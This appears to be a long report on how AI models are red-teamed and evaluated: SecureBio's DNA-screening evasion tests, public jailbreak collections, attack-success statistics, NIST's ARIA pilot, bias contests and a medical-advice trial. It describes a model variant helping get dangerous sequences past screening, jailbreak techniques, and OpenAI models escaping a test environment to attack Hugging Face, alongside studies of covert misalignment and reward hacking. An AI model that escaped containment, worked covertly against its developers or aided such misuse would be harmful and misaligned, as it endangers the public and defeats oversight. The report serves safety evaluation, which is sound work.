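In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous sequences past the screening done by companies that make DNA to order. The variant without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The variant without classifiers should still have refused, as earlier models always had, but it refused only 2.1% of requests. In some cases it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one but gave methods that might also work for the dangerous one.

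After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request in the test. In the versions with full safeguards, classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so no number of ordinary users making the same requests could have noticed the fault. It would have appeared only when someone got past the classifiers or when OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

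If the classifiers miss 1% of dangerous requests, 100 out of every 10,000 would reach the model. The early variant would refuse about two of them, and the updated one would refuse all 100 if it behaved as it did in the test. The estimate for the updated variant may be too optimistic, since a request disguised well enough to fool the classifiers may also fool the model. But the example shows why a weakness in the model is worth fixing even when the classifiers catch most dangerous requests.

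SecureBio's work was only partly red-teaming in the strict sense. Much of it used fixed sets of questions and tasks, and its virologists added their own manual tests. A perfect refusal rate on a fixed set shows that the known fault is gone, but it is much weaker evidence that the model would refuse requests a determined attacker had rewritten many times.

### Persistence and domain knowledge

Finding a jailbreak mostly takes patience and a feel for how models respond, and rarely requires advanced mathematics. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft found that simple, handwritten attacks often worked as well as methods that calculate the best attack from a model's internal workings, and sometimes better.

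Security experience helps attackers see the product as a whole. In one operation, Microsoft's team combined several weaknesses, none of which was enough on its own, to run code and extract private user data. Someone using the product for work would be very unlikely to carry out those steps in that order by accident.

Judging a chatbot's answer takes a different skill from getting past its safeguards. A chatbot tricked into discussing a pathogen may give instructions that sound expert but would fail in a laboratory. A jailbreaker without training in biology might report these as a serious breach, or overlook a short remark that solves a hard practical problem.

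For this reason, OpenAI distinguishes red-teaming, which it uses to test particular safeguards, from what it calls expert probing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, biology specialists tried their own scenarios on a version of the model trained to answer any request, including harmful ones. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

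The second score matters more for public safety but is harder for an expert to give, because a specialist can tell whether a protocol is correct but has to imagine where a beginner would get stuck. Models may also be surpassing the experts who judge them. On a test of difficult virology questions, SecureBio found that GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered about 61% of those it didn't refuse, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. An expert can still check an answer by looking things up or doing the experiment, but a quick reading is less reliable when the model knows more than the reader.

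Cyber capabilities have advanced just as fast. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Ordinary use would give little sign of such an ability, because the few people who ask a chatbot to spend five hours breaking into something are either testing it or attacking someone.

### Jailbreaks that the public finds

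Non-experts also find effective jailbreaks. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts succeeded in 95% of attempts against versions of ChatGPT, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise observe that handwritten jailbreaks circulate on forums far more widely than machine-generated ones, which researchers have studied intensively.

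Most people who write these prompts attack the model on purpose, for fun, status or access to forbidden content, so they are closer to unpaid red-teamers than to ordinary users. Shen and colleagues identified 28 accounts that kept improving their jailbreaks for more than 100 days, longer than either of Anthropic's challenges lasted.

The public's success shows that expert campaigns leave gaps. A few hundred people can't try every language, disguise and line of argument that millions will try, and a new model or feature creates new openings. Anthropic made a similar point in a statement quoted by VentureBeat, writing that its simulated tests of high-stakes situations are likely to catch behaviour that testing with real users would miss, but that no single research team can explore all the useful scenarios.

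Public discovery does not replace expert testing either. Forums contain only the jailbreaks that their inventors chose to share, and the inventors seldom know whether the resulting answers would work in a laboratory. The 240 days also show that publication does not guarantee a fix. A developer that relies on the public to find jailbreaks therefore has to search for shared ones and fix them quickly, and for the most severe hazards even a short delay may be too long.

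### What an attack result can support

One successful attack proves that a weakness exists. How serious it is depends on factors such as whether the model's answer was correct, whether the attack works repeatedly, and whether the attacker could have found the same information in a textbook.

A failed campaign supports a much narrower claim, that attackers with this skill, this much time and this kind of access did not get past the safeguards. In Anthropic's first challenge, 183 participants spent an average of about 16 hours each without finding a universal jailbreak. If future attackers were like them and spent as long, the rule of three described earlier would give an upper limit of 3/183, or about 1.6%, for the share who would succeed. Among 10,000 such attackers, up to about 160 might find a universal jailbreak, and any one of them could publish it for others to use. Real attackers may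 be better funded or more patient, in which case this limit does not apply.

What expert testers find can depend as much on their access and time as on their skill. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about its short evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in 2025. METR expected that more effort would have produced higher scores, and it did not consider testing before release "a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

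Attack success rates are easy to misread because they depend on what one counts. In the Gray Swan competition, about 3.3% of attempts succeeded, which may sound reassuring. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.033)^10 ≈ 0.29

after ten attempts, and about 97% after a hundred. Attempts are not really independent, since attackers learn from failures and copy what works, while some targets may resist everything. The rate per attempt is still a poor guide to whether a persistent attacker will get through.

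An attack success rate can also stay the same while prevalence changes. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked about half the time. If one session in 100,000 had encountered it, it would have succeeded in about one in 200,000. If criminals had then spread it to one session in 1,000, it would have succeeded in about one in 2,000, a hundredfold rise in prevalence.

To estimate harm, a developer therefore needs to know how often people will attack, which no red team can measure. The developer may not need that estimate for a rare and catastrophic hazard. If one successful attack could cause mass casualties, proof that an attack works is reason enough to delay the release until the developer fixes the weakness.

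### Criticisms of red-teaming and practitioners' replies

The harshest criticism is that companies use red-teaming to look careful. Feffer and colleagues argue that offering it as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They point to the 2023 US executive order on AI, which mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should take part, what they should look for or what should happen to their findings.

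Their six case studies support the criticism. Companies often set testers a broad goal, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope of varied results. But some testers with limited time kept attacking the same topic because it was easy, and left harder risks untested. A long list of successful attacks can therefore cover very few kinds of risk. In half of the cases, the organisers published no examples of what the testers had found, so outsiders can't judge whether a clean result reflects strong defences or weak attacks.

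Feffer and colleagues want companies to continue red-teaming, but propose that organisers state in advance which version they are testing, which threat they are considering, who the testers are, how much time the testers have and what will count as success. They also propose that organisers report afterwards what they found and how they will fix it. Anthropic's challenges and SecureBio's assessment meet much of this standard, so the criticism applies more to vague exercises than to red-teaming in general.

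Bullwinkel and colleagues answer some of the sceptics by drawing on the experience of Microsoft's red team, which was founded in 2018 and had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. They recommend starting from the harm that could result and working back to the ways someone might cause it, which directly counters testers' drift towards easy attacks. They also insist that red-teaming is different from running a safety benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, because people can explore new kinds of harm while a benchmark can only measure those already defined. In one operation the team linked a jailbroken language model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from start to finish.

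Microsoft says its red-teaming method "does not assume adversarial intent", in reply to the complaint that red-teamers consider only malicious users. Its team has posed as grieving users and average ones as well as attackers. But the team cannot learn from such role-play which accidents are common.

The number of operations measures how much work the team has done, not how much it has missed. To learn what its red team missed, a company would have to compare the team's findings with the failures that appear after release. Microsoft's red team identifies risks but has no power to repair products, and the product teams decide how to reduce those risks.

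Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) objects that outside testers have often seen only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Some dangers arise earlier, while a company is training a model or using it internally. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, argues that no test of a finished model could have caught this. Ordinary users could not have caught it either, because there was no product for them to use yet.

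### Red-teaming in OpenAI's release process

OpenAI has since moved some of its testing earlier. Its policy *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use by employees and release to outside users. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

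During research, OpenAI uses teams of its own models as attackers that try to escape their isolated computing environment or reach the internet. Before employees use a model more widely, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. Before public release, it runs further safety tests and examines alerts from internal use, and outside parties test the most capable models and their protections against misuse.

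Red-teaming still involves human attackers. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI describes human and automated red-teaming before release, and a network of outside experts who take part. The September system card for GPT-6 Astra has separate sections on fixed jailbreak tests, jailbreaks that develop over several messages, and alignment evaluations by AISI and Apollo.

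The results help determine a model's capability level. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. The "Critical" level also requires safeguards during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, because with suitable tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

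Under the framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Red-teamers do not make the release decision. OpenAI has said publicly that it held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, that needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has also faced doubts about its capacity for this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

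This process is much stronger on catastrophic misuse than the one that approved the sycophantic GPT-4o. But it still directs outside testing at the most capable models and at misuse, so a personality change in an existing model might not qualify, as the GPT-4o update did not in April 2025.

### The embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its work from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the plans for several of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, add details of their own agreements. In the table, reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended.

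| Assessor | What it covers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a later test of its monitors | Sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks from early December, without payment |
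| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and publishes some findings |

These first assessments address Apollo's complaint about timing because they focus on training and internal use. They may also find hidden misbehaviour that neither a jailbreaker nor a customer could see. They are not designed to find out how conversations with a released model affect the public, although Transluce may show whether OpenAI's tests for manipulation work.

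The assessors' independence has limits. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the board's safety committee will receive its full findings. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and how the restrictions affected its conclusions. Apollo can report much the same, and OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

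In September, Sam Altman promised outside researchers "employee level" access. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and the questions they will study, but considers the promise unfulfilled. The restrictions matter most if the assessors find nothing, because readers will then need to know what the assessors were allowed to examine.

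## Experts and non-experts on the same task: the DEF CON, university and NIST exercises

Specialists who attack safeguards have more skill than ordinary users, and their task is to make the system fail. When they find a fault that users missed, either difference could explain it. A developer needs better testers if skill matters most, but if the task matters most, it could learn many of the same things by asking members of the public to try to make the system fail.

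To separate the effect of expertise from the effect of being told to attack, an organiser would recruit experts and non-experts, tell half of each group to attack a system and the other half to use it, and compare the four groups. The exercises at DEF CON, at an American university and at NIST each covered only part of this design.

### Non-experts as attackers

In an early study, published in 2022, Anthropic told crowdworkers to make its models "behave badly". They made 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes and four types, and drew out responses ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical advice. Models trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no such trend. Anthropic needed many attempts of ordinary quality to see this pattern, and untrained people could supply them. But a crowdworker's failure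 to break a model is weak evidence about what a specialist could do with it.

In August 2023, a public contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, let 2,244 people attack language models in 50-minute slots. They sent about 164,000 messages, an average of 73 each, and made 2,702 submissions. They found it hard to make the models break rules but easy to make them say inaccurate things.

An attacker who wants a model to break a rule has to overcome training and filters meant to prevent it. Asking about something obscure or including a false assumption in a question may be enough to produce an inaccuracy, and people do both by accident. Ordinary users therefore probably encounter the failures that contestants found easy to produce. They are less likely than contestants to notice these failures, because someone who asks a question in earnest often doesn't know the answer, while a contestant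 who sets a trap usually does.

The time limit also favoured finding inaccuracies over jailbreaks. Fifty minutes is plenty of time to elicit a false claim about history, but attackers in the expert programmes sometimes refined a jailbreak over weeks. People who go to a hacking conference are also not a cross-section of the public, so the contest may overstate what a typical person could do.

### A university contest to find bias

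In autumn 2023, Guo, Venkit and colleagues ran a contest that gave non-experts a narrower goal, described in *Exposing AI Bias by Crowdsourcing*. They invited students, staff and faculty at an American university to get biased output from any public AI tool. Entrants had three weeks to post a screenshot and explain in their own words why the output was biased. Community votes and an expert panel decided the winners, and the top prize was $1,000. The contest attracted 52 participants and 75 valid prompts, most of them written for ChatGPT.

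A screenshot can capture a fluke, so the researchers put 66 of the prompts into a standard form and ran each one 20 times on each of nine models. They counted 53 of the 66, or 80%, as reproducible. Their threshold was low, however. If a prompt asked the model to write something, a single biased answer from any of the nine models was enough. With 180 answers per prompt, a bias that appears in only 2% of answers would pass almost every time:

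1 − (1 − 0.02)^180 ≈ 0.97

The 80% figure is good evidence that the entrants found real weaknesses, including some shared by models they had never tried, but it does not show that those weaknesses are common.

Guo and colleagues later interviewed nine participants and identified seven strategies. Four also appear in experts' work: giving the model a role to play, forcing it to choose in an invented scenario, feeding it false information, and claiming the request was for research. The other three relied on what participants knew about society. Participants asked about subjects they had studied, raised political controversies, or looked for groups they expected to be scarce in the training data.

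One participant with a master's degree in religious studies asked about religion, because they could tell when an answer was incomplete. Another asked ChatGPT for ten love stories, and none included a gay couple. A third asked for pictures of academics winning awards at a computer science conference and got only men.

The researchers contrast these strategies with technical methods from the literature that the participants did not use. One is token smuggling, which disguises forbidden words so that a filter misses them. Another is many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a long prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. But no team of experts entered the contest under the same rules, and a request for ten love stories contains no forbidden words to disguise. The contest's goal may explain the choice of methods just as well as the participants' background does.

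"Non-expert" is also a loose description of these people. At least five of the nine interviewees studied or worked in computing fields, including cybersecurity. The religious studies graduate was an expert in the subject they tested, though not in AI.

The love stories are the clearest example of how the task affects what people find. An ordinary user who wants a love story asks for one, and a single story about a man and a woman is not evidence of bias. Only someone who asks for ten stories and counts how many are about a man and a woman can see the pattern. This takes no expertise, but people rarely do it unless they are looking for a fault.

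Local knowledge can matter as much as technical skill. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, describe a challenge in Singapore in late 2024 that looked for bias across nine countries and languages. They argue that a company's own red team tends to use the company's categories of harm and overlook those users would name. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, the nonprofit that ran the exercise, so they have an interest in the approach. Still, a tester who doesn't know the local history behind an insult can easily miss it, however good they are at jailbreaks.

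### Simulated experts and simulated users

Researchers can hold the task constant by having one language model make the same kind of attack in different roles. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tries this with a method called PersonaTeaming, which builds on RainbowPlus. RainbowPlus automatically rewrites known harmful requests for different categories of risk and styles of attack, such as misspelling. PersonaTeaming also tells the model to rewrite the request as a particular person would. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, answered them and judged whether the answers were unsafe.

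The researchers wrote four personas by hand. Two were "red-teaming experts" (a political strategist and a historical revisionist), and two were "regular AI users" (a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor). In other runs the model generated new personas to suit each request. Every setting had 200 rounds of ten rewritten prompts, or 2,000 attacks.

| Persona added to RainbowPlus | Attack success rate | Rounds with at least one success | Diversity score |
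|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Political strategist | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Historical revisionist | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Generated experts | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Generated users | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The diversity score is 1 minus a measure of how many words the prompts share. If four of the ten words in one prompt also appear in another, their similarity is 0.4 and their diversity 0.6. The researchers also measured how much the tricks varied, because two prompts can use different words for the same trick. They converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They subtracted the most similar unsuccessful prompt from each successful one, which leaves roughly the change that made the attack work, and averaged the distances between these changes. Generated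 users scored 1.11 and generated experts 0.97, so the users' successful attacks were somewhat more varied on this measure too.

The simulated experts had clearly higher success rates. With generated personas, about 460 of the experts' 2,000 attacks worked, compared with about 300 of the users'. Yet the two groups had at least one success in almost the same share of rounds, 47% and 46%. The experts did better because more of their ten variants worked in the rounds where any did. A developer who only wanted to know whether ten attempts would find a weakness would have learned about as much from either group.

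The experiment is weaker evidence about real people. Every persona was an attacker, because the instructions told the model to produce a harmful prompt whether it was playing a strategist or a yoga instructor. The same model also supplied all the knowledge, so an "expert" persona changed its style and choice of topic more than its skill. The best persona, the historical revisionist, probably did well because it set requests in the past, such as the 1920s, which happened to get around GPT-4o's safeguards. The two fixed experts differed by 0.10, twice the difference between the political strategist and the users.

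Deng and colleagues acknowledge that personas can be stereotypical, and they do not claim that theirs act as people with these backgrounds would. The phrases most typical of the mother persona's successful attacks included "secretly" and "mom discreetly", which sound more like a caricature than a real parent. In one successful attack, the persona asked how a concerned mother could argue for keeping a gun at home despite legal restrictions. A real parent could ask that without intending an attack, and calling it a successful attack would then mean little.

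### How instructions limit what testers find

In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used controlled simulations to test whether the wording of a red-teaming task matters. They first reviewed 228 earlier works on red-teaming, 38 with human attackers and 190 with automated ones. The instructions varied greatly. Anthropic's crowdworkers in 2022 got a broad goal and no worked examples, while some automated attackers got prompts of more than 500 words. Some instructions never defined harm, and others listed categories with criteria for each. The time allowed ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

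The researchers took five real instructions written for human red-teamers, including Anthropic's. A language model rewrote each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, which gave 45 instructions. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle version named loss of life, and the most specific version added instructions for making a particular poison. The same model wrote 100 attacks from each instruction, and the researchers sent each attack to five models, 22,500 in total. Of these, 20,812 produced usable answers.

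On average, 18.3% of attacks succeeded with the broadest instructions, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most specific, but the pattern varied by type of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the success rate fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it dipped at the middle level and was highest with the most specific instructions.

Attacks on one model, GLM-5.2, succeeded 13.9% of the time when the attackers' instruction named physical harm in general, but 5.3% of the time when it named the poison. The rate probably fell because the attackers then asked for something the model was well trained to refuse. An organiser who used only the specific instruction would think the model much safer than an organiser who used only the general one.

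Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions contained worked examples (21.7%, against 14.4% without) and less often when they defined harm (15.1%, against 18.7% without). An example gives an attacker something to copy, while a definition may prompt an attacking model to ask for exactly what the target refuses. These two results are less certain than those on detail, because the researchers compared existing templates rather than adding or removing examples and definitions themselves. With only five templates, some other difference in wording could be responsible.

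In the researchers' statistical model, the properties of the instructions accounted for only about 6% of the variation in success. Adding the template, the kind of harm and the target model raised this to about 10%. The attackers were language models, which are known to be sensitive to wording, so human red-teamers might respond less or differently to the instructions. The main patterns still held when a stronger model wrote the attacks.

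Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise cannot certify that a system is free of harms testers were not asked to look for. This applies more to the subject of the instructions than to their phrasing, since testers who are told to extract forbidden content have no reason to look for flattery. But all 45 instructions were for attacks, so the experiment did not measure what happens when the task changes from attacking a system to using it.

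### The same applications, attacked and used

NIST's pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme comes closest to comparing experts and non-experts on the same task. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven chatbots, each designed to plan meals, plan travel or discuss television series without spoilers.

Humane Intelligence ran the red-teaming with NIST in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enrol, and 457 people did. The organisers particularly invited AI researchers, security professionals, lawyers and policymakers, so the red team mixed experts with members of the public. The participants' skill evidently varied, because the organisers picked the red team for a second event from the 30 highest scorers.

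The two groups received nearly opposite instructions. With the travel planner, red-teamers tried to get confident falsehoods, such as directions for driving from San Diego to Honolulu, while field testers planned a trip they might take. With the television application, red-teamers tried to extract plot twists, and NIST told them that spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information. They could also win by getting the application to withhold harmless facts. Field testers asked about series they had not seen or finished and continued until they had what they wanted.

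Besides red-teaming and field testing, NIST ran a third kind of test, model testing, which used a short list of fixed prompts.

### How NIST calculated the risk score

*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) explains the scoring and gives results for three of the applications. Testers filled in questionnaires, and annotators read the conversations and answered set questions, such as whether the application had broken a rule or given out-of-date information. The researchers converted every answer to a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers for greater risk. They combined the answers within each group, then averaged the testers' score with the annotators'. The overall score is the highest score from the three kinds of test.

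For the travel planner, red-teamers' answers scored 2.24 and annotators' labels of the same sessions scored 3.52, giving red-teaming an average of 2.88. The field test scored 2.36 and the fixed prompts 0.72, so the overall score was 2.88, the highest of the three. This score combines complaints about stilted dialogue with breaches of safety rules. It is not a probability, so it does not mean that 29% of conversations went wrong.

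| Application | Red-teamers | Annotators of red-team sessions | Red-teaming score | Field testers | Annotators of field-test sessions | Field-test score | Fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 2.24 | 3.52 | 2.88 | 1.67 | 3.06 | 2.36 | 0.72 |
| Television guide | 3.34 | 3.75 | 3.55 | 5.00 | 3.58 | 4.29 | 2.29 |
| Meal planner | 3.05 | 3.74 | 3.39 | 2.03 | 3.56 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

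Greenberg and colleagues warn against comparing the applications with one another, since each combined a different model with a different task, and the scores have no uncertainty estimates. Comparisons within a row are more reasonable, though they lack uncertainty estimates too.

### Red-team scores and field-test scores

Red-teaming revealed more risk than field testing for the travel and meal planners, but less for the television guide. That exception arises because the researchers took the median of the field testers' five questionnaire scores but the mean of the red-teamers' two. Field testers gave the guide 5.00 each for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying answers, 1.67 for inaccurate ones and 0 for revealing spoilers. The median of these scores is 5.00, but the mean is 3.33. Using the mean instead would lower the field-test score from 4.29 to 3.46, just below the red-teaming score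 of 3.55, and red-teaming would then reveal more risk in all three applications.

The two groups also filled in different questionnaires. The red-teamers' score was based on how many attacks had worked and whether the answers were relevant, while field testers rated helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and safety. A difference between their scores could therefore come from the questionnaires.

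The annotators' labels allow a fairer comparison, because the annotators judged both kinds of session on many of the same points:

| Fault found by annotators (red-teaming / field test) | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 3.87 / 3.42 | 5.40 / 3.26 | 4.24 / 2.50 |
| Did not work as claimed | 2.11 / 0.72 | 3.19 / 2.29 | 3.15 / 1.88 |
| Out-of-date information | 3.18 / 2.81 | 3.59 / 4.11 | 3.35 / 5.12 |
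| Low-value information | 4.69 / 7.41 | 4.69 / 7.42 | 4.69 / 7.42 |

People who tried to make the applications break their rules got more violations than the field testers did, but the field testers also got many without trying, especially from the travel planner. Two of the applications gave the field testers more out-of-date information than they gave the attackers. Someone who wants to cook dinner or choose a series asks about current products and programmes, while an attacker trying to elicit an allergen or a plot twist may never ask about them.

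The scores for low-value information are almost identical across the three applications, which is unlikely to be chance. They probably reflect how the annotators used the label or how NIST combined their answers. Annotators applied six other labels to both red-teaming and field-test sessions. The average score across those six was 3.07 in red-teaming and 2.34 in the field test for the travel planner, 3.66 and 2.95 for the television guide, and 3.39 and 2.92 for the meal planner. Red-teamers therefore exposed more faults overall, but the averages differed by less than one point on a ten-point scale.

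This gap is smaller than the difference in instructions might suggest. One possible reason is that the red-teamers were not very good. Another is that NIST counted a rule as broken when an application withheld something it should have provided, which happens easily in ordinary use.

The fixed prompts produced the highest score, 6.30 for the meal planner. They were requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, with versions for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone who wanted "the more raw, the better". One engineer typically ran such scripts, and the sample was small. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or that the prompts did not resemble real use. Some prompts began "Actually, this is what I meant", which makes little sense unless the model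 retains the previous request.

### Users' perceptions and annotators' labels

Field testers rated the travel and meal planners more favorably than the annotators did. They gave the travel planner 1.67 and the meal planner 2.03, while the annotators gave them 3.06 and 3.56 (lower scores are better). A user sees whether an answer is pleasant and seems to work, but an annotator with a checklist may also notice that a recommended route no longer exists.

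The television guide shows the difference most clearly. NIST asked field testers whether the application had revealed spoilers, and their score was 0, the best possible. Annotators gave the same sessions 3.26 for broken rules. Part of the gap arises because annotators also counted harmless information that the application withheld. But users also have difficulty judging spoilers, because a person who has not seen the end of a series may read that two characters marry without knowing that this gives away the finale.

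Users nonetheless disliked the television guide more than the annotators did, rating it at the midpoint for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. An application that avoids spoilers by saying very little could get these ratings, and only people who wanted the information would miss it. Field testers' reports are therefore good evidence that an application fails to help them, but poor evidence about faults they lack the facts to recognize.

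Red-teamers, too, gave lower risk scores than the annotators of their sessions for all three applications. NIST anticipated that attackers might not always recognise success, and used a questionnaire to ask how often a violation had been obvious. In 111 of 741 judgements, even the annotators could not decide whether an application had broken a rule.

### The size of the pilot and what could follow it

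The published scores come from very few people. Greenberg and colleagues used questionnaires from 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers, along with annotations of 196 sessions. NIST's annotators labelled 508 conversations in the whole pilot. If all 19 field testers tried an application and none met a particular failure, it could still affect about 15% of users (the 95% upper bound, from solving (1 − p)^19 = 0.05). One or two unusual testers could also have changed several of the scores.

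The pilot also doesn't separate the effects of skill and task. People enrolled specifically as red-teamers, and those who volunteer to attack AI systems probably know more about them than those who agree to plan a meal. The extra rule-breaking in the red-team sessions could therefore come from the instructions, the people or both. The difference in subject matter more likely comes from the instructions, because field testers had no reason to ask for directions across the Pacific.

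In the pilot, NIST chose which questions would count towards the risk score only after testing had finished, which may be why the two questionnaires have so little in common. NIST has said that future evaluators can make this choice while designing the tests. It has also said that it wants to add estimates of uncertainty and perhaps give some answers more weight than others. In September 2026 it published an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of ARIA evaluations in general.

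An organiser who used such a plan could separate skill from task with little extra effort by recording each recruit's experience and then randomly assigning recruits to attack the application or use it. The organiser would mainly need more people. If 20% of one group and 30% of the other met a failure, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 290 people in each group, or 580 in total. The 457 people who enrolled for NIST's red-teaming exercise would have made up most of that total.

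## Medical advice: a trial with ordinary users

NIST's field testers planned meals and trips, tasks that rarely have a single right answer. Medical advice allows a stricter test, because doctors can agree in advance on what is wrong with an invented patient and where that patient should go for help. Medical advice is also a common use of chatbots. *CARE-Bench* (2026), which introduces a test for medical chatbots, cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of US adults said they had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a health professional.

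*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of chatbots for medical advice, led from Oxford, with 1,298 adults in the UK. The researchers asked participants to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, not to attack the chatbots, and most participants got both wrong.

### How the trial worked

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, on conditions from the common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario suggested. The researchers combined these lists to decide which answers to accept.

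The scenarios included irrelevant details, as patients' own stories do. VentureBeat describes one about a 20-year-old student who gets a crippling headache on a night out and finds it painful to look down. He also drinks regularly, shares a flat with six friends and has just finished stressful exams. He has a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, and needs emergency care.

The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally used at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

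Participants chose from five levels of care: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, an urgent appointment, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the conditions behind their choice, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if at least one condition was on the doctors' list. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models to see how well they did without a user in between.

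### Models, participants and controls

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using a model | 34.5% or less | 44.2% or less |
| Control group | 47.0% | No significant difference from participants using a model |

The models could identify the conditions, but people who consulted them named a relevant one less often than the control group, who mostly searched the web. Bean and colleagues put the control group's odds of success at 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. VentureBeat, which also reports the control group's 47.0% success rate, describes this as "76% more likely", but that confuses odds with probabilities. A success rate of 47% means odds of 0.47/0.53, or about 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of about 0.50 for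 the chatbot users, or a success rate of about 34%. The control group was therefore about 40% more likely to succeed, which is still a large difference.

The results for level of care are less dramatic. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time on average, so even a participant who described everything and followed the advice would often have chosen the wrong level of care. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were. With 600 participants in each group, the trial had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of eight percentage points, so it could have missed a small benefit or harm from the chatbots.

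### Two conversations that went wrong

One participant, given a scenario about gallstones, told Command R+ that they got "severe stomach pains lasting up to an hour", which could make them vomit and seemed to coincide with a takeaway meal. They left out where the pain was and how often it came, two details that would have helped point to gallstones. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as their answer.

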